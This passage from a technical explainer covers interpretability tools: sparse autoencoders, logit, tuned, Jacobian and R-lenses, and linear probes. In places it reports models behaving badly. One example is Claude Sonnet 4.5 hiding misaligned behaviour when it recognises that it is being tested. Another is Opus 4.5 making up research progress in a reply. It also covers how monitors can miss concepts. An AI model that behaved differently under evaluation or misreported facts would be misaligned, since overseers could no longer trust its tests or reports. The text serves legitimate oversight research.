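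A worst case that almost never happens may not matter to a language model, however. Vompa proved that when the directions are random and the set of active concepts is fixed in advance, the overlaps usually cancel, and a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough, without the square. With a million concepts, 100 of them active and a permitted error of 0.5, Garg and colleagues' construction needs about 2.2 million dimensions. Vompa's formula needs about 15,000 for a 99% chance of success in the absence of other noise. A stream as wide as K3's would meet Vompa's condition for up to 46 active concepts. These figures are cautious because they come from proofs that guarantee success, and a real model could do better by choosing its directions well.

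A transformer might also pack concepts more densely than a linear probe can read. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out step-by-step nonlinear decoding. If a trained model does this, its later layers could use concepts that a linear probe can't read because of interference.

The best direction for reading a concept may differ from the direction in which the model writes it. Garg and colleagues show that accurate reading requires each concept's probe to be nearly perpendicular to the directions in which the model writes the other concepts. The written directions can even be close to one another if the vectors involved are long enough.

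### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the toy models, the experimenters knew the concepts in advance. In a real model, an observer has only the activations and must infer the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this without labels. It looks for a long list of directions, called a dictionary, such that a few of them are enough to rebuild any given activation. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer they want to study. It processes an activation h in four steps:

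1. The encoder multiplies h, after subtracting a learned constant vector, by a matrix with one row per dictionary entry. This gives every entry a score.
2. The sparsity rule sets most scores to zero. In the "top-k" version, it removes negative scores and keeps only the k largest of the rest, perhaps 64 out of 131,072.
3. The decoder multiplies each surviving score by that entry's direction and adds the results, along with the constant vector, to get a rebuilt activation ĥ.
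4. The loss is the squared distance between h and ĥ. Training adjusts both matrices and the constant to reduce it over millions of activations.

An older version of the sparsity rule keeps every positive score but adds a penalty to the loss in proportion to their sum. In either version, we can write the result as

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b + error

where most of the aᵢ are zero. *From What to How* (2025) uses this form, with the error as an explicit term, for a model that processes images.

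In the two-number stream from the first section, suppose the dictionary's directions are (0.6, 0.8) for "spider", (0.8, −0.6) for "eight" and (0, 1) for "French". The activation is two units of "spider", or (1.2, 1.6). If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and the constant is zero, the scores are 2, 0 and 1.6. The score for "French" is entirely interference from "spider". A rule that keeps only the largest score removes it, and the decoder rebuilds (1.2, 1.6) exactly. Without the rule, the decoder would add 1.6 units of "French" and get (1.2, 3.2).

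The sparsity rule can't fix everything, because the encoder still computes each score in one linear step. Vompa argues that standard sparse autoencoders therefore face the same limits as linear probes. Some newer designs instead repeatedly choose a direction, subtract its contribution, and score what is left.

Training does not name the directions it produces. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which its score is highest and ask a person or, more often, a language model what they have in common. A careful researcher then checks whether the label predicts the scores on new text. The label is a hypothesis, and it can be wrong even if the autoencoder rebuilds activations well.

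### What large dictionaries contain

Researchers have found thousands of directions with plausible labels. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the largest dictionary for Google's model, they checked which entries were active together and found 114,762 pairs in which one entry appears to be a special case of the other. Some of these pairs linked into longer chains, such as music, jazz and John Coltrane, or food, potatoes and hash browns.

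Larger dictionaries can separate meanings that smaller ones mix. One entry in the 4,096-entry dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, the Transformers toys and films, and Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*. The largest dictionary had separate entries for the electrical device and the franchise.

Sparse autoencoders have revealed directions in language models that few people would have thought to look for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists several successes of the method: directions that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or thing, signs that a model was planning ahead, and a hidden goal that experimenters had trained into a model.

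Some entries are active on more than 10%, or even 50%, of tokens, although the method assumes that concepts are rare. Researchers wondered whether these entries were training errors. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that they reflect real properties of the model. Some track a token's position in the text, and others relate to the model's uncertainty about the next token. A model needs such information almost everywhere, so the sparsity assumption fits some concepts better than others.

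### What the dictionaries leave out

No sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations perfectly. In *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026), a dictionary of 50,000 entries, with 1,024 active at a time, explained 86.4% of the variance in a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. The missing 13.6% includes information that affects the model's output. When Claflin replaced the activations with their rebuilt versions, the model's predictions changed about three times as much as they did after random errors of the same size. Wes Gurnee had earlier found a factor of 2 to 4.5.

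Claflin suspects that the missing part records how concepts combine, as when "surprise" means something different next to "birthday" and next to "diagnosis". A second network that predicted the missing part from the active entries reduced the error by 23%, but 95.5% of that correction came from the network's linear part. Claflin accepts that a much larger autoencoder might learn the same thing, so most of the improvement isn't evidence of special combinations.

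The dictionary's entries also depend on its size. A general concept in a small dictionary can split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and the narrow entries can then absorb the general one. In an example from Peng and colleagues, one entry in a 512-entry dictionary responded to words that begin with "a", including 96% of those that begin with "ab" and 88% of those that begin with "ap". In a dictionary with 2,048 entries, the closest match responded to only 24% of the "ab" words and 34% of the "ap" words. Separate entries covered "ab" and "ap", and each contained some of the direction for "a".

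The sparsity rule favors merging the directions because a word like "abbey" then takes one active entry, rather than the two it would take if the dictionary kept "a" and "ab" apart. Someone watching the entry for "a" would conclude that most "ab" words don't begin with "a", even though the activation contains the information that they do.

Peng and colleagues argue that this problem is temporary. They proved that if activations are sparse sums of fixed "atomic" directions, then under certain conditions a small dictionary finds the most common directions, and larger dictionaries keep those and add rarer ones. As predicted, about 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a close match in every larger one. The general entry for "a" also recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they let more entries be active in the smaller dictionaries, which suggests that an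 overly strict sparsity rule causes much of the splitting.

These results are encouraging, but they come from embedding models, and the residual stream may not behave the same way. Two directions also counted as a match with a cosine as low as 0.7, or an angle of about 45 degrees. Random directions would almost never be that close, but directions 45 degrees apart can still represent different concepts. About 30% of the directions did not persist. Earlier work found that even two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different entries if they start from different random points.

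### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

If a dictionary's labels describe what a model has learned, they should fit much worse when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) by training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Automated scores for how well the labels fit did not distinguish these transformers from trained ones.

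As with probes on untrained networks, the reason may be that random layers don't erase the token embeddings, so one direction may respond reliably to "river" and another to punctuation. A label such as "mentions of rivers" would then accurately describe the input and score well, but it would show nothing about what training had added.

Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has found the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known directions. The autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only about 9% of the true directions. Many different dictionaries can fit the same activations, and the loss doesn't favor the one that matches the concepts.

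### The comparison with simple probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. They built classifiers from dictionary entries and compared them with simple probes on a large collection of labelled datasets. The dictionary entries gave no consistent advantage.

A Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active entries. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, measuring accuracy and sparsity taught the team little, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the method to be useful.

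The team learned more from trying sparse autoencoders on specific tasks. It had predicted that a classifier using a few interpretable entries would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data than an ordinary probe, because it should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. This was mostly false. Results were also poor on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and in December 2025 it said it had given up the broader goal of fully reverse-engineering networks in favour of problems where it could measure progress.

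Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release influenced the team. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for this awareness by comparing activations on prompts that described a test with those on prompts that described a real user. When they subtracted this direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

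### When you don't know what to look for

All of these comparisons give probes an advantage, because the researchers knew which concept they wanted and could collect examples of it, whereas sparse autoencoders are designed for observers who can't. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders did well when the DeepMind team needed hypotheses about unexplained behaviour, but lost to probes and simple steering when the team already had a concept in mind.

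This defence is reasonable, and it suggests a way to combine the two methods. An autoencoder can provide evidence that a model represents, say, the suspicion that it is being tested, and a researcher can then write examples and train a probe for that concept. The earlier problems remain, though. A missing dictionary entry is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept, because the concept may be in the unexplained error or split among other entries. Neurons' output directions now provide another set of candidates that requires no labels.

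Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes how researchers look for dictionary entries that are active in transcripts where a model behaved worryingly, including entries for distress and for awareness of being tested. They can then use such an entry as a probe on other transcripts. Other researchers use dictionary entries during training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), for example, penalises selected entries to stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned when developers fine-tune it on a narrow task.

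The main practical difficulty is the number of scores. If 64 entries are active at each token, a 500-token reply produces 32,000 scores, many of which concern grammar or particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore averaged the residual stream over each whole conversation turn and trained an autoencoder on the averages. A reply of any length then has only 64 active entries.

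Anthropic tried this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The strongest entries of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest entry of the averaged one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the averaged entries as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with the averaged entries and 95% with the ordinary ones, which often identify specific words. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

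## Reading activations through the model's own vocabulary

A lens uses the rows of the unembedding to score an activation for every token, then ranks the tokens by score. Each row already corresponds to a token, whereas someone has to interpret the directions a sparse autoencoder finds. A lens also doesn't require anyone to choose a concept or collect labelled examples beforehand.

Training fits the unembedding to the final activation, but the intermediate results of a computation are in earlier activations. The three main lenses deal with this mismatch in different ways.

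### The logit lens

The simplest lens ignores the mismatch. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 as the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to an activation h from any layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

Yang and colleagues used this kind of reading to look for "Stevie Wonder" in LLaMA-2. The method works best near the end of the model, where few blocks remain to change the stream. In earlier layers, the list can turn into nonsense because the remaining blocks may still transform a concept before it reaches the unembedding. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic give an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a prompt whose hidden step was "Mars" and whose answer was "red". The logit lens found both words in the later layers, but before 58% of the model's depth it listed fragments such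 as "vah" and "valea".

Even sensible lists are easy to misread as a record of how the model reaches its answer. The DoLa method is based on the assumption that factual knowledge emerges gradually across layers, so it favours tokens whose logit-lens probability rises most between an earlier layer and the last. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. It helped the original Llama model and, on most measures, Pythia, but made little difference to the others or slightly harmed them. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low and then began to rise at the same layer. The lens could therefore show when a model began to favour possible answers, but comparing the last layer with earlier ones did little to identify the true answer.

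### The tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, described the logit lens as "often brittle" and added a correction for each layer:

softmax(W_U norm(A_l h + b_l))

Each layer l has its own matrix A_l and constant vector b_l. Training adjusts these to make the lens's output match the model's final prediction as closely as possible, while the model's weights stay frozen. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the output better and more reliably than the logit lens. It works well for finding how early a model's answer becomes predictable, but less well for finding the steps that lead to the answer.

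### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, also uses one matrix per layer but derives it from the model's own computation. Suppose we change one coordinate of an activation by a tiny amount and let the model finish. Every coordinate of the final activation may change in response, both at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these responses. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in final coordinate i per unit of change in coordinate j. The lens uses an average of many such tables:

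J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and about 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The lens is then

softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector alone, this is the logit lens.

Averaging matters because a single prompt's Jacobian also reflects how the model uses a concept in that prompt. In the spider prompt, slightly strengthening the "spider" direction might mainly make the model more likely to output "8". Few other prompts ask about legs, so the average mostly reflects the direction's general tendency to make the model output "spider", now or later.

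Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request, attributes most of the lens's measured advantage to its use of later positions. For example, in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model already retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", even though "basketball" is unlikely to come next. A lens based only on the next token can easily miss it.

In a toy example, the residual stream has two numbers, and the unembedding's row is (1, 0) for "eight" and (0, 1) for "spider". The activation is h = (1, 0), and the remaining layers rotate every vector counterclockwise by 90 degrees, so J has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). We can leave out normalisation because all these vectors have length 1.

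Logit lens: h = (1, 0), which scores 1 for "eight" and 0 for "spider"

Jacobian lens: Jh = (0, 1), which scores 0 for "eight" and 1 for "spider"

The logit lens gives "eight" and the Jacobian lens gives "spider". The Jacobian lens is right, because the remaining layers will turn (1, 0) into the direction that makes the model output "spider". We can also find (1, 0) without an activation. The rows of W_U J, which Gurnee and colleagues call J-lens vectors, give one direction per token at that layer, and the row for "spider" is (1, 0).

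Real layers do far more than rotate vectors, and J is only an average of local approximations, but the mismatch in the toy case also occurs in a real model. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, a token's J-lens vector is nearly perpendicular to its logit-lens vector, although neither lens gives useful lists that early. In the last few layers, the two vectors nearly coincide.

Computing the matrices takes one backward pass per coordinate for each prompt, using the same procedure that finds derivatives in training. For a stream as wide as Kimi K3's, 1,000 prompts would require about 7 million passes. A much smaller sample is enough for most purposes. Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 prompts gave a better lens than the other two methods. Once the matrices are computed, reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication before the usual unembedding.

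### Why the tuned lens skips to the answer

The tuned lens learns what usually follows from an activation, while the J-lens measures what a small change to the activation would do. Suppose an activation has a "spider" component s that is always 0 or 1. The remaining layers preserve it, and one of them also adds two units of "eight" whenever s is above 0.5. When s = 1, the final activation contains one unit of "spider" and two of "eight".

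A tuned lens can fit this outcome perfectly by multiplying s by 1 for "spider" and by 2 for "eight", so it ranks "eight" first even at a layer where the model has not yet computed it. For the J-lens, we raise s from 1 to 1.01. This raises "spider" by 0.01 but leaves "eight" unchanged, because s was already above the threshold. The derivative is 1 for "spider" and 0 for "eight", so the J-lens ranks "spider" first.

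Nanda gives the same explanation, that a trained map picks up concepts that later layers will compute, whereas a tiny change is too small to set off that computation. But a tiny change can sometimes affect later computation. For example, the neuron in the first section wrote "eight" in proportion to "spider" whenever it was active, so its derivative would not be zero then. Averaging helps because the neuron is inactive in most texts and its derivative there is zero, while the "spider" component still passes through.

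On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards. "Mars" appeared lower in some lists, behind likely outputs. In the first third of the model, the matrix A_l had almost no effect, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the constant b_l, which is the same for every activation. The improvement there therefore didn't depend on the activation.

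Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known hidden steps, which included two-step questions, arithmetic, misspelled words and rhymes. The J-lens found the hidden step most reliably on every set, and the tuned lens did worst overall. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and on passages that evoke an unnamed concept, but large on the other four sets. When the task was to predict the model's next token, however, the tuned lens did best at every depth, and the J-lens did worst through most of the network.

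The J-lens's developers designed this comparison, and every hidden step was a word with its own token, which suits lenses. But the two rankings are compatible, because the direction that best predicts an answer can differ from the one that holds an intermediate step.

### Words on the way to an answer

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it answered 49. They tracked the ranks of 21, 42 and 49 in the J-lens's list at the last position. None ranked highly in the first third of the model, then all three began to climb. Their ranks separated at about 71% of the model's depth. The number 21 reached the top first, followed by 42 about 8 percentage points later and 49 only in the final layers. This order matches the steps of the calculation, 4 + 17 = 21, 21 * 2 = 42 and 42 + 7 = 49. Nanda finds the result compelling but notes that the graph shows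 only a sample of the layers, so the steps may be less sharply divided than they look.

Lists can also contain ideas unrelated to the text the model is writing. Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". After the letters "crook" in "crookedly", the top token was "orange" over a range of layers. Other middle layers gave "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking". In the final layers the list switched to "edly", the next piece of the word. When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared at the same place, followed by "seven" in later layers.

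In follow-up tests, mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to put it at the top of a list in most trials, and an instruction to focus on it added only a little. Without a mention, the concept almost never appeared. The lists are therefore better evidence that an activation can hold something unrelated to the next word than that the model follows an instruction to think about it.

The switch to "edly" is typical. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens lists intermediate concepts mainly between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Earlier lists are mostly noise, and later ones mostly predict the next token, so reading only the last layers reveals little that isn't already clear from the output.

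The lists are perhaps most useful when they suggest an explanation that nobody had considered. In one audit, Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received invented search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them in its reply and made up research progress instead. The J-lens's lists at the false results contained "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", so the model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it retrieves. Nanda, though an experienced reader, admits that the transcript would not have suggested this explanation.

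### The J-space

A ranked list often contains several similar words because their J-lens vectors overlap. To get a less repetitive description, Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation by a sum of J-lens vectors:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here vᵢ is the J-lens vector for token i. No aᵢ may be negative, and at most k may be positive, where k is usually 25 or less. The J-space is the set of all such sums. Gurnee and colleagues compare its role to that of the "global workspace" in a theory of the brain, but the definition doesn't depend on this comparison.

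The J-space is a union of cones that start at zero, one for each choice of k tokens. Its name has led some readers to mistake it for a subspace, like a plane in three-dimensional space. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and k is 1. Each cone is then a single ray. The J-space contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it doesn't contain their sum, (1, 1), or the vector (−1, 0), and a subspace would have to contain both.

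A real vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has coordinates, and the J-lens vectors typically span the whole stream. We could then build any activation from these vectors if we allowed any number of them and negative weights. So the model doesn't have a separate set of dimensions for things it can put into words. The J-space is distinctive because a few tokens are enough to describe any point in it.

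By this measure, a small set of J-lens vectors leaves most of an activation unexplained. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors typically improved the approximation more than random directions would. Together they explained at most 10% of the activations' variance beyond what a random set explained. The comparison with random directions is necessary because, in a large vocabulary, some vectors will fit an activation by chance. For a stream as wide as K3's, the best 25 of 150,000 random directions would explain about 5% of an activation.

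Although this part accounts for a small share of the variance, interventions suggest that it has a disproportionate influence on some answers. The sparse autoencoder entries outside the J-space mostly concerned syntax and other bookkeeping, which a model needs to write fluent text but would rarely need to name.

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) found a similar imbalance by another method. For eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda defined a region of the stream by taking the unembedding direction of the predicted token and adding the directions along which activations varied most across prompts. On prompts with one-word answers, this region had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, however wide the stream was. The thousands of remaining dimensions aligned only weakly with the next token, but disturbing them still disrupted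 the model's text. The region differs from the J-space because it is not built from J-lens vectors, so its size is not direct evidence about the 10% figure. Both results suggest that reading an activation only through the vocabulary misses much that the model needs.

### How to misread a list

The J-lens has labels only for concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine, and "blackmail" may appear only as "black". A concept that no short word describes may not appear at all.

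The names a lens can list also depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen models have single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" in Qwen's lists. These tokens tended to appear where a text was ambiguous, as in crossword clues or a line that might be verse. A model without such tokens might represent the same thing, but a lens would have no token to list for it.

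Gurnee and colleagues developed a "template lens" for longer words. They had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words but stop just before it. They ran the model on these passages and used the activations at the end to find a direction for each word:

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average activation before word w, and μ is the average over all the words. Σ describes how the coordinates vary together, so multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to variation common to many words. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable. The template lens could read "photosynthesis" where the J-lens found only "phot", and it worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But because it learns from what the model is about to say, it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate steps, as the tuned lens does.

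Even when the right words are available, it is easy to read too much into a list of tokens. A lens always ranks some token first, even if the activation is random. "Absolutely" looks like agreement but could be the start of "absolutely not". A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related.

The J-lens can also produce a group of related words. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens produced "whale", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". The presence of "submarine" doesn't show that the model was considering submarines. After eight animals, the lens's lists were full of animal names, including many that had not appeared in the text. Together, the tokens probably stood for their shared category. When the words in the text were unrelated, only about six of the words the model had read appeared at any one position, even counting every middle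 layer.

Some lists make no sense to anyone. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how often this happens, or whether the cause is noise, a concept without a token, or content that people fail to recognise.

A word's absence from the J-lens's lists is even harder to interpret. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width and broke the new line at about the right place. It must have kept track of the line's length, yet no numbers appeared in the lists. When the question was how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the same passage. In another test, the model chose an adjective where the grammar required one, but "adjective" entered the lists only when the question was about the part of speech. The model had the information in both versions of each test, but a monitor that looked only for the word would have missed it when the question wasn't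 about it.

### Results on other models

Nanda's team built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts. Nanda reports that it reproduced the core claims, but the individual results are uneven:

- The lens found the English concept behind prompts in other languages and the correct spelling of misspelled words.
- Scores were low on passages that evoke an unnamed concept. Nanda counts this as a success because the test accepted only one word and related words ranked much higher than others.
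- On two-step questions, the effect of the hidden step was weak, and changing the answer's direction always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, since a pair such as France and Paris may have related directions.
- The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimenter error or because Qwen is a weaker model.

The clearest example of a J-lens following a computation, the sequence 21, 42, 49, has therefore still not been successfully replicated in this model. Nanda is confident largely because the original experiments were strong, particularly those that changed hidden steps, but is less certain about some finer claims about the J-space.

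Nanda expects the J-lens to be good at generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. It will miss important things and produce many false positives, and Nanda would not be surprised if it did not help in a particular investigation. Sparse autoencoders probably capture more of the important concepts, along with many more unimportant ones, but they take more effort to train. Nanda judges that in tests with an automated auditor, the J-lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders and, in some settings, about as well as natural language autoencoders. It did much worse at detecting reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. This may be partly because the word "reward" is ambiguous by itself.

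An independent attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2 failed. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small that the experimenter tested, and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium. Raising the number of training sequences from 30 to 150 didn't help.

The J-lens did worse in the main test, which compared how well each lens predicted the model's next token. This is no surprise, because the J-lens also predicts the next token poorly on Claude. It also did worse in a second test, which is more troubling because that test compared predictions one to five tokens further ahead, where the J-lens should have an advantage. Neither test checked whether a lens could find a hidden step, so the central claim remains largely untested on GPT-2.

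Small size alone probably doesn't explain the failure. A tutorial page, *The Jacobian lens*, reports that the J-lens beat the logit lens on all six test sets in a model with 0.8 billion parameters. On misspelled words, the J-lens scored 0.781 and the logit lens 0.432. However, the J-lens scored near the minimum on poetry and unnamed concepts, so its lead on those two sets means little.

### Words that appear everywhere

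The GPT-2 experiments also revealed a general problem with ranked lists. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a learned constant, which gives each token a bonus that doesn't depend on the activation. This bonus correlates at about 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency in text. A common word can therefore rank high partly because it is common.

Removing the bonus changed the ranks a lot. At the earliest layer, the correct token's median rank worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. The logit lens still ranked the correct token higher, so token frequency doesn't explain why the J-lens did worse. But token frequency can make a lens look better than it is. When the experimenter set all but the largest 1% of the entries in J to zero, the J-lens appeared to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. Its lists were full of commas, spaces and other filler,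 with only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts.

The RMS normalisation in many current models adds no such constant, but a similar problem can arise from the activations themselves. In models that read images, the same uninformative tokens tend to top the list for every picture. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* traces this to a large component that different images share. Its solution is to average the activations for a set of ordinary photographs and subtract this average, μ, before applying the lens:

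score for token w = u_w · norm(J(h − μ))

where u_w is the token's row in the unembedding. What remains is closer to what distinguishes this picture from others. The paper also represents a concept by a set of related tokens instead of its name alone, which makes the reading less dependent on one word. Subtracting an average has a cost, since a concept that really is present in most images will tend to disappear from the lists.

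### Repairs for the early layers

The noise in the first third of the model has two possible explanations. Early activations may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the J-lens may fail to read it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) supports the second explanation. Errors can build up as the derivative passes back through dozens of layers, so the R-lens changes the rules for computing it. The model's forward computation stays exactly the same. In ordinary, non-expert models there are three changes:

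1. The R-lens treats the number that normalisation divides by as a constant. Otherwise, in an activation that consisted only of "spider", more "spider" would have no effect, because normalisation would cancel the increase. The derivative would give no credit to the only concept there.
2. It treats the nonlinearity in an MLP block as multiplication by a fixed number.
3. Many MLP blocks multiply two branches together, and the R-lens halves the credit each branch receives. If both branches equal 3, the output is 9. Counting the full effect of each branch would give a total credit of 18, and halving it restores 9.

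The R-lens often finds the same concepts many layers earlier:

| Token the lens reads | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi", in a question about a capital city | Japan | layer 2 | layer 14 |
| "Jordan", after "Michael" | basketball | layer 4 | layer 20 |
| "aganst" | against | layer 4 | never |
| "Verona" | Italy | about layer 5 | ranked below 1,000 |

These examples were selected, but the R-lens also found more hidden steps on average in all but the smallest models tested. Its advantage grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The R-lens also produced far fewer meaningless tokens in early layers. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses, provides the J-lens and R-lens as matched pairs. Both were fitted on 25 prompts with identical forward passes, so any difference between their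 lists comes from the rules for the derivative.

So the early layers do contain readable concepts. In the table, these are mostly facts associated with the current word, such as Verona's country, so they don't show that the model reasons in several steps that early. Unlike the J-lens's matrix, the R-lens's matrix doesn't measure the exact effect of a small change, so the case for the R-lens depends on how well its readings do in tests. In most of the models tested, removing the R-lens's directions for hidden steps harmed the answers more than removing the J-lens's did.

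Anthropic described a further version, the J++ lens, in October 2026. The original J-lens weights every position equally in its average, even though some positions have very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. These weights mostly discard the clusters that produce poor lists. The J++ lens also adopts the R-lens's rules and removes spurious tokens. In Anthropic's preliminary tests, it found hidden steps more reliably than either predecessor.

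The J++ lens still applies a single matrix per layer, so it takes no more compute to use. The filtering needs care, because a strange token may be noise or may be the only sign of an unfamiliar concept. A lens tuned to produce lists that make sense to people could hide those signs along with the noise.

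## Testing for a chosen concept with a trained probe

A linear probe tests for one chosen concept, such as lying, even if that concept has no token of its own. A lens instead lists tokens, and the reader has to notice which ones matter. Simple probes detect a chosen concept as well as sparse autoencoders do, but training them requires labelled examples.

### Making a probe

1. Collect texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, and label them.
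2. Run the model on each text and record the activation at one layer, either at a single position, such as the last token, or averaged over several.
3. Find a direction w and a threshold that separate the two groups.
4. Test the result on texts that played no part in step 3.

The simplest way to find w is to subtract the average negative activation from the average positive one. Suppose the stream has two numbers. Two texts with the concept give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two without it give (0, 2) and (2, 2). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so

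w = (4, 2) − (1, 2) = (3, 0)

The usual threshold is the score of the point halfway between the averages:

w · (2.5, 2) = 7.5

The positives score 9 and 15 and the negatives score 0 and 6, so the probe classifies all four correctly. Dividing w and the threshold by 3 gives the unit vector (1, 0) and a threshold of 2.5, which define the same classifier.

The other common method, logistic regression, turns the score into a probability:

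P(concept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

It adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. With almost no penalty, w points along (1, −1) in our example, because this direction leaves the widest gap between the groups. With a very strong penalty, w points in almost the same direction as the difference of means.

Both probes classify the four texts perfectly, but they disagree about a new activation at (4, 4). The difference of means gives it a score of 12, far above the threshold, while the probe along (1, −1) gives it 0, the same as one of the negatives. Probes can disagree much more on real streams. If there are fewer texts than coordinates, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training texts is not evidence that it has found the concept.

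Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on separate texts. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, instead tracks how far apart the two groups are at each layer l:

S(l) = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖ / √(½ (tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B))

The numerator is the distance between the two groups' means. In the denominator, tr Σ is the average squared distance of a group's points from their mean. In our example, tr Σ is 2 for the positives and 1 for the negatives, so S = 3/√1.5, or about 2.4.

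Henry computed this curve for seven concepts, including sentiment and negation, in 35 models, and it often had several peaks. In Pythia-1.4B, the curve for the order of events in time peaked around layer 4 and again around layer 12. The average was 2.2 peaks per concept and model, but this number depends on the cut-off for counting a bump as a peak, and Henry set it low. S(l) only roughly predicts how well a probe would do, because it ignores the direction in which the activations spread. The curves still suggest that looking only at a single "best layer" can miss part of how a concept develops.

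### Did the model know it, or did the probe learn it?

High accuracy on new texts shows that a concept is readable in texts of that kind. It doesn't show whether the model uses the concept, or how much of the computation needed to identify it happened in the probe rather than in the model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem with parts of speech. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs might use grammatical information in the model's activations, or it might only recognise each word and memorise its usual label. To measure how well a probe can memorise, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only succeed on them by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity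 as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model that predates the widespread use of transformers:

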